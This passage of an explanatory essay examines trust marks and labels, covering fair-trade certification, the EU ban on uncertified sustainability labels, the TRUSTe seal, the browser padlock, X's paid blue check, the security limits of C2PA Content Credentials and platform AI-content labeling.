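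Evidence from Costa Rica is more favorable. Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn followed the country's coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and found that certified mills sold at higher prices and earned more, especially when the world price was low and the fair-trade minimum price took effect. Farm owners' incomes rose, but unskilled workers saw no measurable gain, and the incomes of the middlemen who buy and sell coffee fell considerably.

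The two findings are less contradictory than they look. A price floor is worth most when prices crash, and free entry takes time to erode the gains, so their size depends on the years and the place studied. The Costa Rican result also shows that when there are gains, they don't go to the hired pickers a shopper might imagine helping.

### The EU's new test for sustainability labels

Since September 27, 2026, EU consumer law has banned companies from using a sustainability label, such as a green leaf, unless it comes from a public authority or is based on a certification scheme. Directive 2024/825 added the use of any other sustainability label to the EU's list of practices that are always unfair. The term covers voluntary marks about social as well as environmental qualities, so the ban applies to fair-trade labels too.

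The directive also defines what counts as a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, be open on fair terms to any trader able to meet them, and have a procedure for withdrawing the label from traders who break the rules. Someone independent of both the scheme's owner and the trader must monitor compliance, so a company cannot award itself a label.

This should remove labels that no certification scheme backs, and it makes regulators' work easier. They would struggle to prove that a "planet-friendly" coffee harms the planet, but they can write to the seller and ask which scheme certifies it. With fewer empty labels, shoppers may also have less reason to discount the sound ones, as Harbaugh and colleagues' model of label confusion would predict.

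The directive only requires independent checks. It doesn't set how often inspectors must visit or how good their tests must be, and a trader can still pay for the monitoring. A scheme built like the US organic program, under which Constant sold his grain for seven years, should have little trouble qualifying, because that program has public rules, accredited agents and a procedure for revoking certificates.

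## Seals and badges on the web: three marks that stopped meaning what people thought

Unlike organic certifiers, who inspect farms, the certifiers that began selling privacy seals to websites in the late 1990s mostly relied on what the sites told them. The best-known seal, from a company called TRUSTe, is one of three web marks that kept their appearance while the facts behind them changed. The others are the padlock in a browser's address bar and the blue check on Twitter, now called X. Many people kept reading these marks the old way, which helped spammers, phishers and impostors.

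### TRUSTe: a seal that bad sites wanted more

To get the TRUSTe seal, a site described its own data practices, agreed to take part in a complaints process and paid up to $7,999 a year. Users seem to have taken the seal as a sign of a decent business. But TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send to people who registered, and allowed downloads bundled with spyware.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer. He took about half a million of the most visited sites and matched the member lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnline, with ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's robots gave every web form its own email address and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program they found on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman sat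 on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By these counts, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who knew the figures should have trusted a site slightly less for having the seal. The effect is small in absolute terms, since about 95 percent of the sealed sites were trustworthy.

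Sites with sign-up forms and downloads might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail the robots' tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only such sites. The link between the seal and bad behavior weakened but remained statistically significant.

A lax seal attracts bad sites because they have more to gain from it. Suppose 95 of every 100 visitors already trust a famous shop, while only 40 trust an unknown site that offers free gifts. A seal can win over at most 5 more visitors for the shop but up to 60 for the gift site. A strict certifier would reject the gift site, but a lax one sells it the seal, a result economists call adverse selection. In Spence's job market model, education separates strong applicants from weak ones because it is harder for the weak ones to get. Here both sites pay the same fee, and the dishonest one gains more.

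The problem seems to have grown over time. TRUSTe had 28 certified sites in January 1998, and none of them was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings. The untrustworthy share was 1.8 percent in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006, when the list had grown to 1,554 sites. (These figures cover TRUSTe's whole list, while the 5.4 percent covers only members among the most visited sites.) Edelman's explanation is that some users learn slowly, so later members profited from the good name that respectable early members had given the seal. This trend is weaker evidence than the comparison between sites, because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behavior. The tests couldn't detect crooked sites that had already closed, so the early lists may look cleaner than they were.

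Hundreds of firms sought or renewed the seal every year, which suggests that it still persuaded people even though it was a poor guide. Any of these firms could have shown the seal to a random half of its visitors, compared sales, and stopped paying if it made no difference. TRUSTe's own terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

BBBOnline did better, apparently because it vetted sites more closely. It had three dozen privacy rules, and applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with about 7 expected for typical sites, but chance could explain the difference. Among sites with forms or downloads, the paper's table links the BBBOnline seal to less trustworthy sites, again without statistical significance, although according to the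 text the seal keeps its advantage. The evidence that the strict seal worked is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that the lax one failed.

Strict vetting was also slow. BBBOnline had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog, and it eventually closed the program to new applicants. Its reliability seal had some 50,000 members, who received less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members.

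A high refusal rate doesn't by itself make a seal reliable, because it can simply mean that untrustworthy sites are unusually likely to apply. If TRUSTe had refused 12 of every 100 applicants, all of them untrustworthy, about 5 of the 88 it accepted would still have been untrustworthy at Edelman's rate. About 17 of every 100 applicants would then have been untrustworthy, nearly seven times the share among sites without the seal.

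TRUSTe disputed the study, claiming that its conclusions reflected quirks of SiteAdvisor's ratings. Responding to Edelman's main examples, TRUSTe pointed out that it no longer certified Maxmoolah, a site offering "free" gifts that had generated 485 emails a week to a test address, and said that it had listed another site, FunWebProducts, by mistake. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held its certificate for at least 13 months, and that the member list had included FunWebProducts or its near-identical sister sites for at least 17 months.

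The strongest criticism came later, from the US Federal Trade Commission. It alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and that it misrepresented itself as a nonprofit (FTC, 2015). Most of those lapses came after Edelman collected his data, so they can't explain his result. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the company put the missed checks at less than 10 percent of the total, but nobody looking at a seal could tell whether TRUSTe had skipped that site's checks.

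TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each check it skipped. An amount that small would deter very little, though the bad publicity may have cost more. In its advice to other companies, the FTC (2014) observed that seals are "persuasive to consumers, especially for credence claims", which is why it wants them to be truthful.

### The padlock: an accurate mark that people misread

TRUSTe's seal was misleading partly because TRUSTe didn't check enough, but the browser padlock misled people even when everyone behind it did their job. Browsers showed the padlock when the connection to a site was encrypted and a certificate authority, a company or nonprofit that vouches for web addresses, had confirmed that the site's operator controlled the address. Only the more expensive certificates also involved checks on the organization.

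A criminal who registers an address like "yourbank-login.example" controls it and can get an accurate certificate for it. The padlock then means that the victim's connection to the criminal's site is encrypted, so nobody else can intercept the password.

Many people took the browser padlock to mean that a site was genuine. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Account Verification on Social Media*, cite research showing that users confuse encryption, which keeps a connection private, with authentication, which confirms who is on the other end. This confusion did less harm when certificates cost money and took some effort to get, because a throwaway scam page was less likely than a real shop to have one. In 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates automatically and for free. Honest sites that had never used encryption adopted it, and so did phishing sites.

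Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of genuine login pages and 5 percent of phishing pages have a padlock at first. A padlock is then 12 times as likely on a genuine page as on a phishing page, so it is good evidence that a page is genuine. If free certificates raise those shares to 98 and 80 percent, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2 and the padlock provides almost no evidence. But a missing padlock becomes a stronger warning. Its likelihood ratio falls from 0.42 to 0.10, because only 2 percent of genuine pages now lack one.

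Browser makers responded sensibly: they roughly stopped reassuring people about encrypted sites and began warning them about unencrypted ones. Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in 2023. Encryption had become normal, which was good for privacy but meant the padlock was no longer a useful signal.

Some official advice still relies on the padlock. A banner above the US Department of Justice's press release *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) says that a lock or "https://" means visitors have safely connected to the .gov website. This is correct as long as they also check that the address ends in .gov, which only government bodies can get. Someone who remembers only the part about the lock may think the lock is enough, and a fake government site can copy the banner.

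### The blue check: from proof of identity to proof of payment

Twitter began verifying accounts in 2009 because taking down impostors wasn't working. To get a blue check, an account had to be "active," "notable," and "authentic," and the owner might have to send a photo of a driver's license. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter started selling the check for $8 a month. Subscribers needed a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old, and they weren't allowed to impersonate anyone, but they didn't have to prove who they were.

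The old requirement worked as a signal because a real company's employee could show identification easily, while an impostor would have had to forge it. A subscription costs both of them $8, so the price alone doesn't separate them, which is also the weakness of the Authors Guild's registration fee. A platform can charge for verification and keep an identity requirement. Xiao and colleagues record that Meta also began charging for verification on Facebook and Instagram and dropped its demand that accounts be notable, but kept the requirement that they be "authentic".

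As soon as Twitter began selling verification checks, impostors bought them. One posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that "insulin is now free". Patients and healthcare providers responded with hope and confusion, and Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. Eli Lilly lost billions of dollars in market value, though Xiao and colleagues caution that the tweet's role in the loss is hard to establish.

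In January 2023 the researchers surveyed 299 people, chosen to match the US population by age, gender and race. More than half thought that a blue check still required proof of identity. Older people and those with weaker digital skills were modestly more likely to misunderstand it. The rule had changed only about two months earlier, and most previously verified accounts still had their checks. People who misunderstood the rule would therefore often still have been right that an account with a check had a verified identity. That assumption became much less reliable after X began winding down the old checks in April 2023.

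The researchers also looked at who bought the checks. They sampled 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022, posted by 2.85 million accounts, and compared each account's status just before the change and about two months later. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, posted conservative content or praised Musk were disproportionately likely to gain a check. The political pattern probably reflects who liked the new owner. The cryptocurrency pattern looks more like adverse selection, and Xiao and colleagues read it as a sign that some buyers were exploiting the public's misunderstanding. They didn't measure how many of these accounts were scams, so this is less direct evidence than SiteAdvisor's tests of websites.

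Two experiments from 2019, when Twitter still checked identities, found that the check didn't make readers judge a tweet as more credible. This suggests that it may have mattered less than people assume. But an impostor posing as Eli Lilly only needs readers to believe that the account belongs to the company, and the survey suggests that many would.

### The European case against X

On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that €45 million of the fine was for the blue check. One of the Commission's examples was a verified parody account of Donald Duck. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that this was the first non-compliance decision under the act and that it also covered X's advertising records and researchers' access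 to data.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) finds that the check was a deceptive design and accuses X of misappropriating both the check's history on Twitter and the meaning that similar marks have across the industry. The second charge means that X was also drawing on trust that other platforms had built. X argued that people generally knew what the check now meant, that the Commission's survey evidence was weak, and that Twitter's old verification had its own faults. The Commission rejected these arguments.

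BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X now calls these accounts "premium" instead of "verified". On its help page, X says that it made the change for users in the European Economic Area and that the check doesn't mean it has verified anyone's ID, adding, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for its other two violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

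X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice applied to support them. The department mainly objects to the Commission's claim of jurisdiction over American companies and its decision to hold Musk personally liable, and doesn't address whether the check misled anyone. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission is ready to defend the fine in court.

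### Why people keep trusting the old meaning

Users had few chances to discover their mistake. Someone who registered on a TRUSTe site and got junk mail a month later couldn't know which of the dozens of sites she used had passed on her address. SiteAdvisor could tell because its robots used a new address each time. Impersonation is easier to recognize afterwards, but other readers won't learn from one person's bad experience unless it makes the news.

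As long as people keep trusting the mark, a scammer can pay $8 a month, or $96 a year, for a weakened badge that still has the reputation it earned from 13 years of identity checks. *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), written for the European consumer organization BEUC, describes scam accounts that rent the badge by the month. It puts the cost at $3 and up, but X's help page doesn't list a checkmark in the Basic tier, so the real price is probably higher. It also reports that X's algorithm seems to promote these accounts, which would increase the scammers' return. The evidence is mostly what a user sees while scrolling, so it is better evidence of how the scheme works than of its scale.

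X changed what its badge stood for but kept the picture. Samyn and Rossetti criticize this because a new design would have broken the link with the old meaning. But Twitter also introduced new gold and gray checks for organizations and governments, and more than 80 percent of the people in the 2023 survey misunderstood them. An unfamiliar mark may be useless at first, but it has no reputation yet for cheats to exploit.

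The padlock was the easiest of these marks to retire because browser makers didn't sell it. TRUSTe and X earned money from the sites and accounts that displayed their marks, so they risked losing income as users learned what the marks really meant.

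## Content Credentials: what a signed provenance record proves, and how often it reaches anyone

Content Credentials use the same kind of digital certificate as the browser padlock, but for a picture or recording instead of a website. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard for them. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in February 2021, and companies have since built the standard into cameras, phones, editing programs and AI image generators.

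Content Credentials should be much harder to fake than other marks people see online, because nobody can practically forge a digital signature without the signer's secret key. Anyone can copy a seal onto a web page in seconds. The main problems are the rules for accepting signatures and the many websites that discard the record before anyone sees it.

### How software makes and checks a record

Say a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera first records statements about the picture, called assertions. C2PA (2025) defines 20 standard ones, such as the time or the tool used, and makers can add their own. Every record must contain an assertion about actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the record to this file.

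To tie the record to the picture, the camera calculates a hash, a number computed from the file's bytes. A common kind of hash is up to 78 digits long. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash as the first.

The camera then bundles the assertions into a "claim" and signs it. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signing method, the signer keeps the number 7 secret and publishes the numbers 3 and 33. To sign a hash of 4, the camera raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check this signature by raising 16 to the power of 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone has altered the picture so that its hash is now 5, the numbers don't match. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the secret one, but real keys are hundreds of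 digits long.

A valid signature shows only that the signer had a certain secret key. A certificate authority checks the applicant, then issues a certificate linking the key to a name. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The assertions, claim and signature together form the manifest, which is usually embedded in the file.

A program called a validator checks the record by recalculating the hash, testing the signature, and tracing the certificate back to an authority. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that the record is intact but the signer may not be on the trust list, while "trusted" means that the signer is on it. A reader could easily read too much into "valid", since people can issue certificates to themselves.

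Edits add to the record. If the photographer crops her picture in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest for the cropped file. It also keeps the camera's manifest in the file as a "parent ingredient" and records whether that manifest passed the checks. An ingredient can also be a component, such as a clip in a longer video, or an input, such as the prompt someone gave an image generator. A reader can trace a file back through its ingredients step by step.

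If someone crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, the old hash no longer matches and the record fails validation. A later program can start a new record, but the history between the two records is missing. C2PA's position is that people can still trust the file based on who signed last.

### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that someone with a particular key signed it, and that nobody has changed the protected part of the file since. The signer is often the company that makes the camera or software, so a record signed by Adobe identifies the software and not necessarily the person using it.

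The signed record doesn't prove that the scene is true, and C2PA doesn't claim that it does. *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, gives the same warning. If the photographer had flooded the street herself with a fire hose, the record would be just as valid. Someone could also post her picture, record intact, with a caption naming the wrong city. James Wolf's customers misread his genuine organic certificate in a similar way.

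The signature may not cover the whole file either. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues changed the location data in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The standard allows some data to be left unsigned so that people can remove private details later without invalidating the signature.

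Signers also choose what to include, and the standard doesn't require them to disclose that AI made an image. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with an invisible watermark that marked them as AI-made, then attached valid records that listed only a human edit. The records pass verification even though a watermark detector finds AI, and no tool in use compares the record with the watermark. The researchers' own check, which does, classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including compressed, cropped and screenshot-like copies.

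The experiment has two limits. The researchers signed with their own certificate, so a validator that uses the trust list should rate these records "valid" but not "trusted". A company on the list would risk removal by signing such records. The researchers also knew which watermark to look for. A real checker would have to look for many companies' watermarks, and many AI images have none.

Weak security matters more when a record names a camera than when it names an AI generator. Like other AI labels, a record naming an AI generator is fairly believable even if the security is poor, because people usually have little to gain from making a real photo look like AI. The exception is someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo of, say, a police beating. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* warns of attacks that make AI images look real and attacks that make real images look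 AI-generated.

### Why a missing record proves nothing

A picture can lack a record for many reasons. The camera may not support the standard, the photographer may have left the record out for privacy, somebody may have removed it on purpose, or the picture may be a screenshot, which doesn't keep the record. Perhaps most often, a website removed it without anyone intending to deceive. Social media platforms shrink and re-encode uploaded images, and C2PA acknowledges that older systems routinely strip or corrupt the record in the process.

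The blogger Sean Goedecke notes that a picture sent as a Facebook message and downloaded again loses its manifest. He points out that manifests add tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a large platform. At 100 kilobytes each, the manifests for a billion pictures would total 100 terabytes. Storing them is affordable, but the cost of sending the extra data every time a phone displays a picture adds up. The standard allows a manifest to be stored outside the file, so a platform could send it only to people who ask for it.

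C2PA recommends two ways to find a lost record. The first is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that a detector can read. It has room for little more than an identification number, which a validator can use to look up the full record in an online store. The second is a fingerprint, a summary of how the picture looks that software computes and uses to search for a close match. Fingerprints need no hidden pattern, but they can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Records with these additions are called "durable" Content Credentials.

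Watermarks survive a lot of damage. The one that Nemecek and colleagues used hides 256 bits, and their detector reports a watermark even if a quarter of the bits are wrong. Random guessing gets about half the bits right and would reach three-quarters less than once in a trillion tries, so false alarms should be extremely rare. But they cite research showing that people can remove many kinds of invisible watermark by having an AI model redraw the picture. C2PA also concedes that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

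Microsoft concludes that a signed record can support high-confidence checks, and that linking it to a watermark makes such checks possible on more files, because the watermark can recover a record that someone has stripped. Fingerprints are useful to investigators but not reliable enough for high-confidence checks. Records and watermarks help only with pictures whose makers use them. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used labeling standards like C2PA's.

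### What to make of a file without one

The NSA and its partners advise that a missing record "should not automatically make media less trustworthy", though they foresee that the public may come to suspect such media once records are common. C2PA's July 2026 guidance is to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously". Kaye and Dixon, in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, written for the World Privacy Forum, also note that a missing record can count against a file.

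On current numbers the NSA is right. If 0.22 percent of genuine photographs carried a record and no fakes did, a missing record would lower the chance that a picture is genuine from 50 percent to 49.9 percent. If 90 percent of genuine photographs carried one, a missing record would lower the chance to about 9 percent, and a photographer who turned off the record to protect a source would look dishonest.

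### What independent researchers found

Golaszewski and colleagues, mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, carried out the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One team member, Edward Zieglar, works at the NSA, which a year earlier had encouraged organizations to start preparing to use Content Credentials. Another, Neal Krawetz, is a prominent critic of C2PA, but people can repeat several of the main tests by opening the same file in two validators.

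The team objects to how the standard uses cryptography, not to the cryptography itself, and concludes that people should not yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

**Validators can accept revoked certificates.** An authority can revoke a certificate if a key leaks or a camera turns out to have a flaw. The standard doesn't require validators to check for this, so a forger can keep using a key that is known to be compromised. C2PA made the check optional for privacy, because the usual method sends a query to the authority, which reveals that someone is looking at that signer's file. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download the whole list of revoked certificates, which reveals less, but the standard forbids that.

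**Validators give conflicting results.** The same image can pass in one tool and fail in another, and tools can give different answers about whether AI made it. Readers who know this have to wonder which tool to believe, while others may pick the one that gives the answer they want.

Some provenance records fail validation once the certificate used to sign them expires. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months.

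Signers can prevent this by adding a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside service that the file existed at a certain moment. But the main signature doesn't cover the timestamp, and the researchers found someone could replace it without the validators noticing. This could give a news photo a false date, which can matter as much as a false location.

**Conformance rests largely on self-report.** C2PA runs a program that certifies products as conforming to the standard, and it describes certification as an independent signal that a product works correctly. According to the full technical paper by Golaszewski and colleagues, the version of the program they studied certified products without a technical review. Companies supplied their own evidence, and nobody examined the source code. Like people who saw TRUSTe's seal, buyers of validators can't tell how carefully anyone checked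 the product.

### What C2PA has fixed and how it answers

C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the standard, released in early 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of the remaining concerns.

C2PA publicly answered its critics in September 2025, seven months before the analysis, and covered some of the same issues. It recommends that signers store proof in the record that their certificate was in good standing when they signed, and says they can add timestamps later if the certificate hasn't expired. It also notes that other standards, including the one for signed PDFs, have used the same type of certificate for decades.

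This works well for a company that looks after its records, but less well against a forger, who has no reason to add optional safeguards. It also can't help if someone discovers a flaw only after signing. In its July 2026 guidance, C2PA again called conformance an independent signal and didn't mention the analysis.

The disagreement arises partly because people will use the records for different purposes. An occasional wrong answer is acceptable to someone who wants to know which program exported an advertising image, but not to a court or to a newspaper about to accuse a government of a massacre based on one photo.

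### Cameras that signed AI images

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released new software for its Z6 III camera with an "Authenticity Service" that signed photos under the C2PA standard (Nikon, 2025). On September 4, it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane.

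Nikon suspended the service, stopped issuing certificates and told customers it would invalidate those it had issued. That was the right response, and Horshack said Nikon had done everything it could. But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The validators available at the time also didn't check for revoked certificates unless a user changed the default setting.

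Golaszewski and colleagues report that Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later they gave the signed AI image to two validators that had passed C2PA's conformance program. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

Revocation also hurt honest customers. Nikon told them that the credentials on their photos were no longer valid as proof of origin, because a validator can't tell a real photo from a fake if the same flawed system signed both. USDA faces the same problem when it withdraws recognition from a certifier.

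A year later the service was still off, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). The camera's next update, in October 2026, improved the remote control and fixed several autofocus and exposure problems, but the list of changes in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) contains nothing about authenticity.

Google's system was supposed to be much stronger than Nikon's first attempt. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced that the Pixel 10 would be the first phone line to add Content Credentials to every photo from its camera app. The app had earned the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance program currently defines. But in August 2026, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, the security researcher David Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture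 with a record presenting it as an unedited Pixel photo. He also posted a video that YouTube described as "captured with a camera", though no camera had filmed it.

Buchanan argues that the weakness lies in the security of Android phones and that no realistic patch can fix it. Microsoft is more hopeful about hardware. It concludes that ordinary offline cameras can't produce high-confidence records, but that a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the chip that protects the key, would make their records more trustworthy. Either way, it is difficult to keep a key secret on a phone, because the forger may own the phone.

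Neither case shows that forged credentials are common. Both come from researchers testing the system, and a propagandist has little reason to forge a credential while viewers hardly ever look for one.

### How many pictures have a record

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, runs a crawler that downloads images from websites, most of which appear to be news sites, and checks each image for a signed provenance record, called a C2PA manifest. By July 2026 it had found one on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 percent, up from 0.09 percent in May, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid, one had expired, and one was on an image that had been changed after signing, which usually means that the website's delivery system re-encoded it.

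Four of the 15 were on the IPTC's own website. Of the other 11, OpenAI had signed six, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. An Adobe record can contain an earlier one from a camera, but the crawler doesn't check for these, so it may have missed a few. Even so, in this sample a news reader who found a Content Credential would most often have learned that a picture came from OpenAI's tools.

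With only 15 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.36 percent by chance alone. The crawler also can't tell whether a picture never had a record or a publisher removed it. Its sample doesn't represent the whole web, and pictures on social media could carry records more or less often. But the share would have to be a hundred times higher before a missing record meant much.

The industry measures adoption by how many companies have joined in, whereas the crawler measures how many pictures reach a reader with the record still attached. In February 2026 C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials, though Microsoft describes them only as "supporting" the credentials. C2PA's count of certified products is much smaller, because products can use the standard without being certified. By May 2026 it listed 54 products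 from 31 companies, with more than 120 other companies interested and a queue to join the program.

### What platforms do with the records

Most people will never open a validator, so a record will reach them only if a platform reads it and displays a label such as "AI-generated". Meta, Google and LinkedIn promised in 2024 to help people recognize AI content.

The online publication Indicator, which studies digital deception, tested those promises in October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labeled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the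 records but sometimes use them only internally.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos that it had made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC used the results to work out why each platform missed what it missed:

| Platform | AI posts labeled | Marks recognized |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's C2PA records, but not Meta's plain tags |
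| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's plain tags, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's C2PA records, but not Meta's plain tags |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's plain tags |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's plain tags, but no C2PA records |

The plain tag is a field in the picture's ordinary metadata, where photographers also put captions and credits. Google and Meta read such fields to label AI images (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining IPTC metadata*). The fields are unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can add or delete one.

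LinkedIn and Pinterest probably both scored two-thirds because each missed one of the three companies entirely. Engineers can fix this with existing technology. If the generators used both kinds of mark, as IPTC recommends, and the platforms read both, labeling for these three companies could be nearly complete. Meta has been on C2PA's steering committee since September 2024, yet in March 2026 its generator still didn't seem to add C2PA records and Instagram didn't seem to read them.

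The audits also tested an easy case, because the images came from large companies that try to mark their output and the person who posted them wasn't hiding anything. Someone who wants to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark, so the audited rates probably overstate the share of all AI images that platforms label.

They still show that a missing label is weak evidence that a picture isn't AI-generated. In a feed where half the pictures came from these three companies' generators and half were ordinary photographs, none mislabeled as AI, an unlabeled picture would have a 25 percent chance of being AI at LinkedIn's labeling rate. At Instagram's rate, the chance would be 46 percent, compared with 50 percent before the viewer looked for a label.

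In July 2026 TikTok announced better detection of AI spam and an in-app guide to recognizing AI content, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). It also moved from ordinary C2PA membership to the steering committee. Given Meta's record, it seems too early to give TikTok much credit for the seat before the next audit.

### Labeling duties in the EU, California and China

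When Indicator published its second audit, a US academic who had helped write California's law told the publication that nobody could take the companies' voluntary promises seriously. Governments have begun to replace those promises with legal requirements.

China's rules took effect first, on September 1, 2025. AI services must add a visible label to realistic AI content and a hidden one to the file's metadata, and the rules forbid maliciously removing, forging or hiding either label. Platforms must check for the hidden label and, if they find it, label the post as AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader declares AI use, they label the post "possibly" AI-generated. If they only detect signs of AI use, they label it "suspected". The Western platforms in Indicator's audits could copy this grading.

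The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose them. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give companies whose generators were already on the market until December 2 to add these marks, and that grace period has just ended. The law doesn't prescribe C2PA or any other technique, but a code of practice gives companies more detail on how to comply.

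In the guide *Drupal and C2PA*, Pagano (2026), a web developer who builds labeling tools, explains that publishers must provide a visible label and that a signature in the file is extra evidence. A newspaper could therefore comply without any Content Credentials, but adding them without a visible label wouldn't be enough.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, 2026, after legislators postponed it from January. It requires companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users to build a hidden disclosure into images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that recognizes their own output. From January 1, 2027, large platforms will have to show users the provenance data they find and may not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras must give buyers the option of recording such data.

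The January 2027 duty targets the point where records now disappear, so the IPTC's crawl and Indicator's audits could show within months whether it works. It won't do much about people who use generators that don't mark their output. Platforms also ask creators to declare AI content, as Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* explains, but those declarations depend on the uploader's honesty.

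Mandatory marks have drawbacks too. Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt says Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models because of the EU rules. He objects that a label meaning only "some AI was used" groups people who write in a second language, and some disabled people, with fraudsters.

He also describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that adds Content Credentials, because her distributors require it. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. While filming, she captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing that she wants to pass to reporters anonymously. She has never used AI, but the record in the file could identify her. Her safest course is to strip the record, which would leave the reporters' readers with no signed evidence that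 the footage is real.

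## "Human-made" marks: who checks them, and with what

Some cameras can digitally sign a photograph as they take it, but word processors don't usually sign a novel as it is written. Writers, musicians and illustrators who want people to know they did the work themselves have to rely on a mark and whoever vouches for it. Audiences need such marks only if they can't recognize AI work on their own.

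### What readers, viewers and listeners can recognize

People are worst at telling AI work from human work when it is text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* gathers 34 accuracy figures from 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Only eight are clearly better than guessing: all three for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text and conversation. This count may make people look a little worse than they are, because many of the studies were tiny. For example, two admissions raters for a physical therapy program identified AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, but two people are too few to count as clear evidence.

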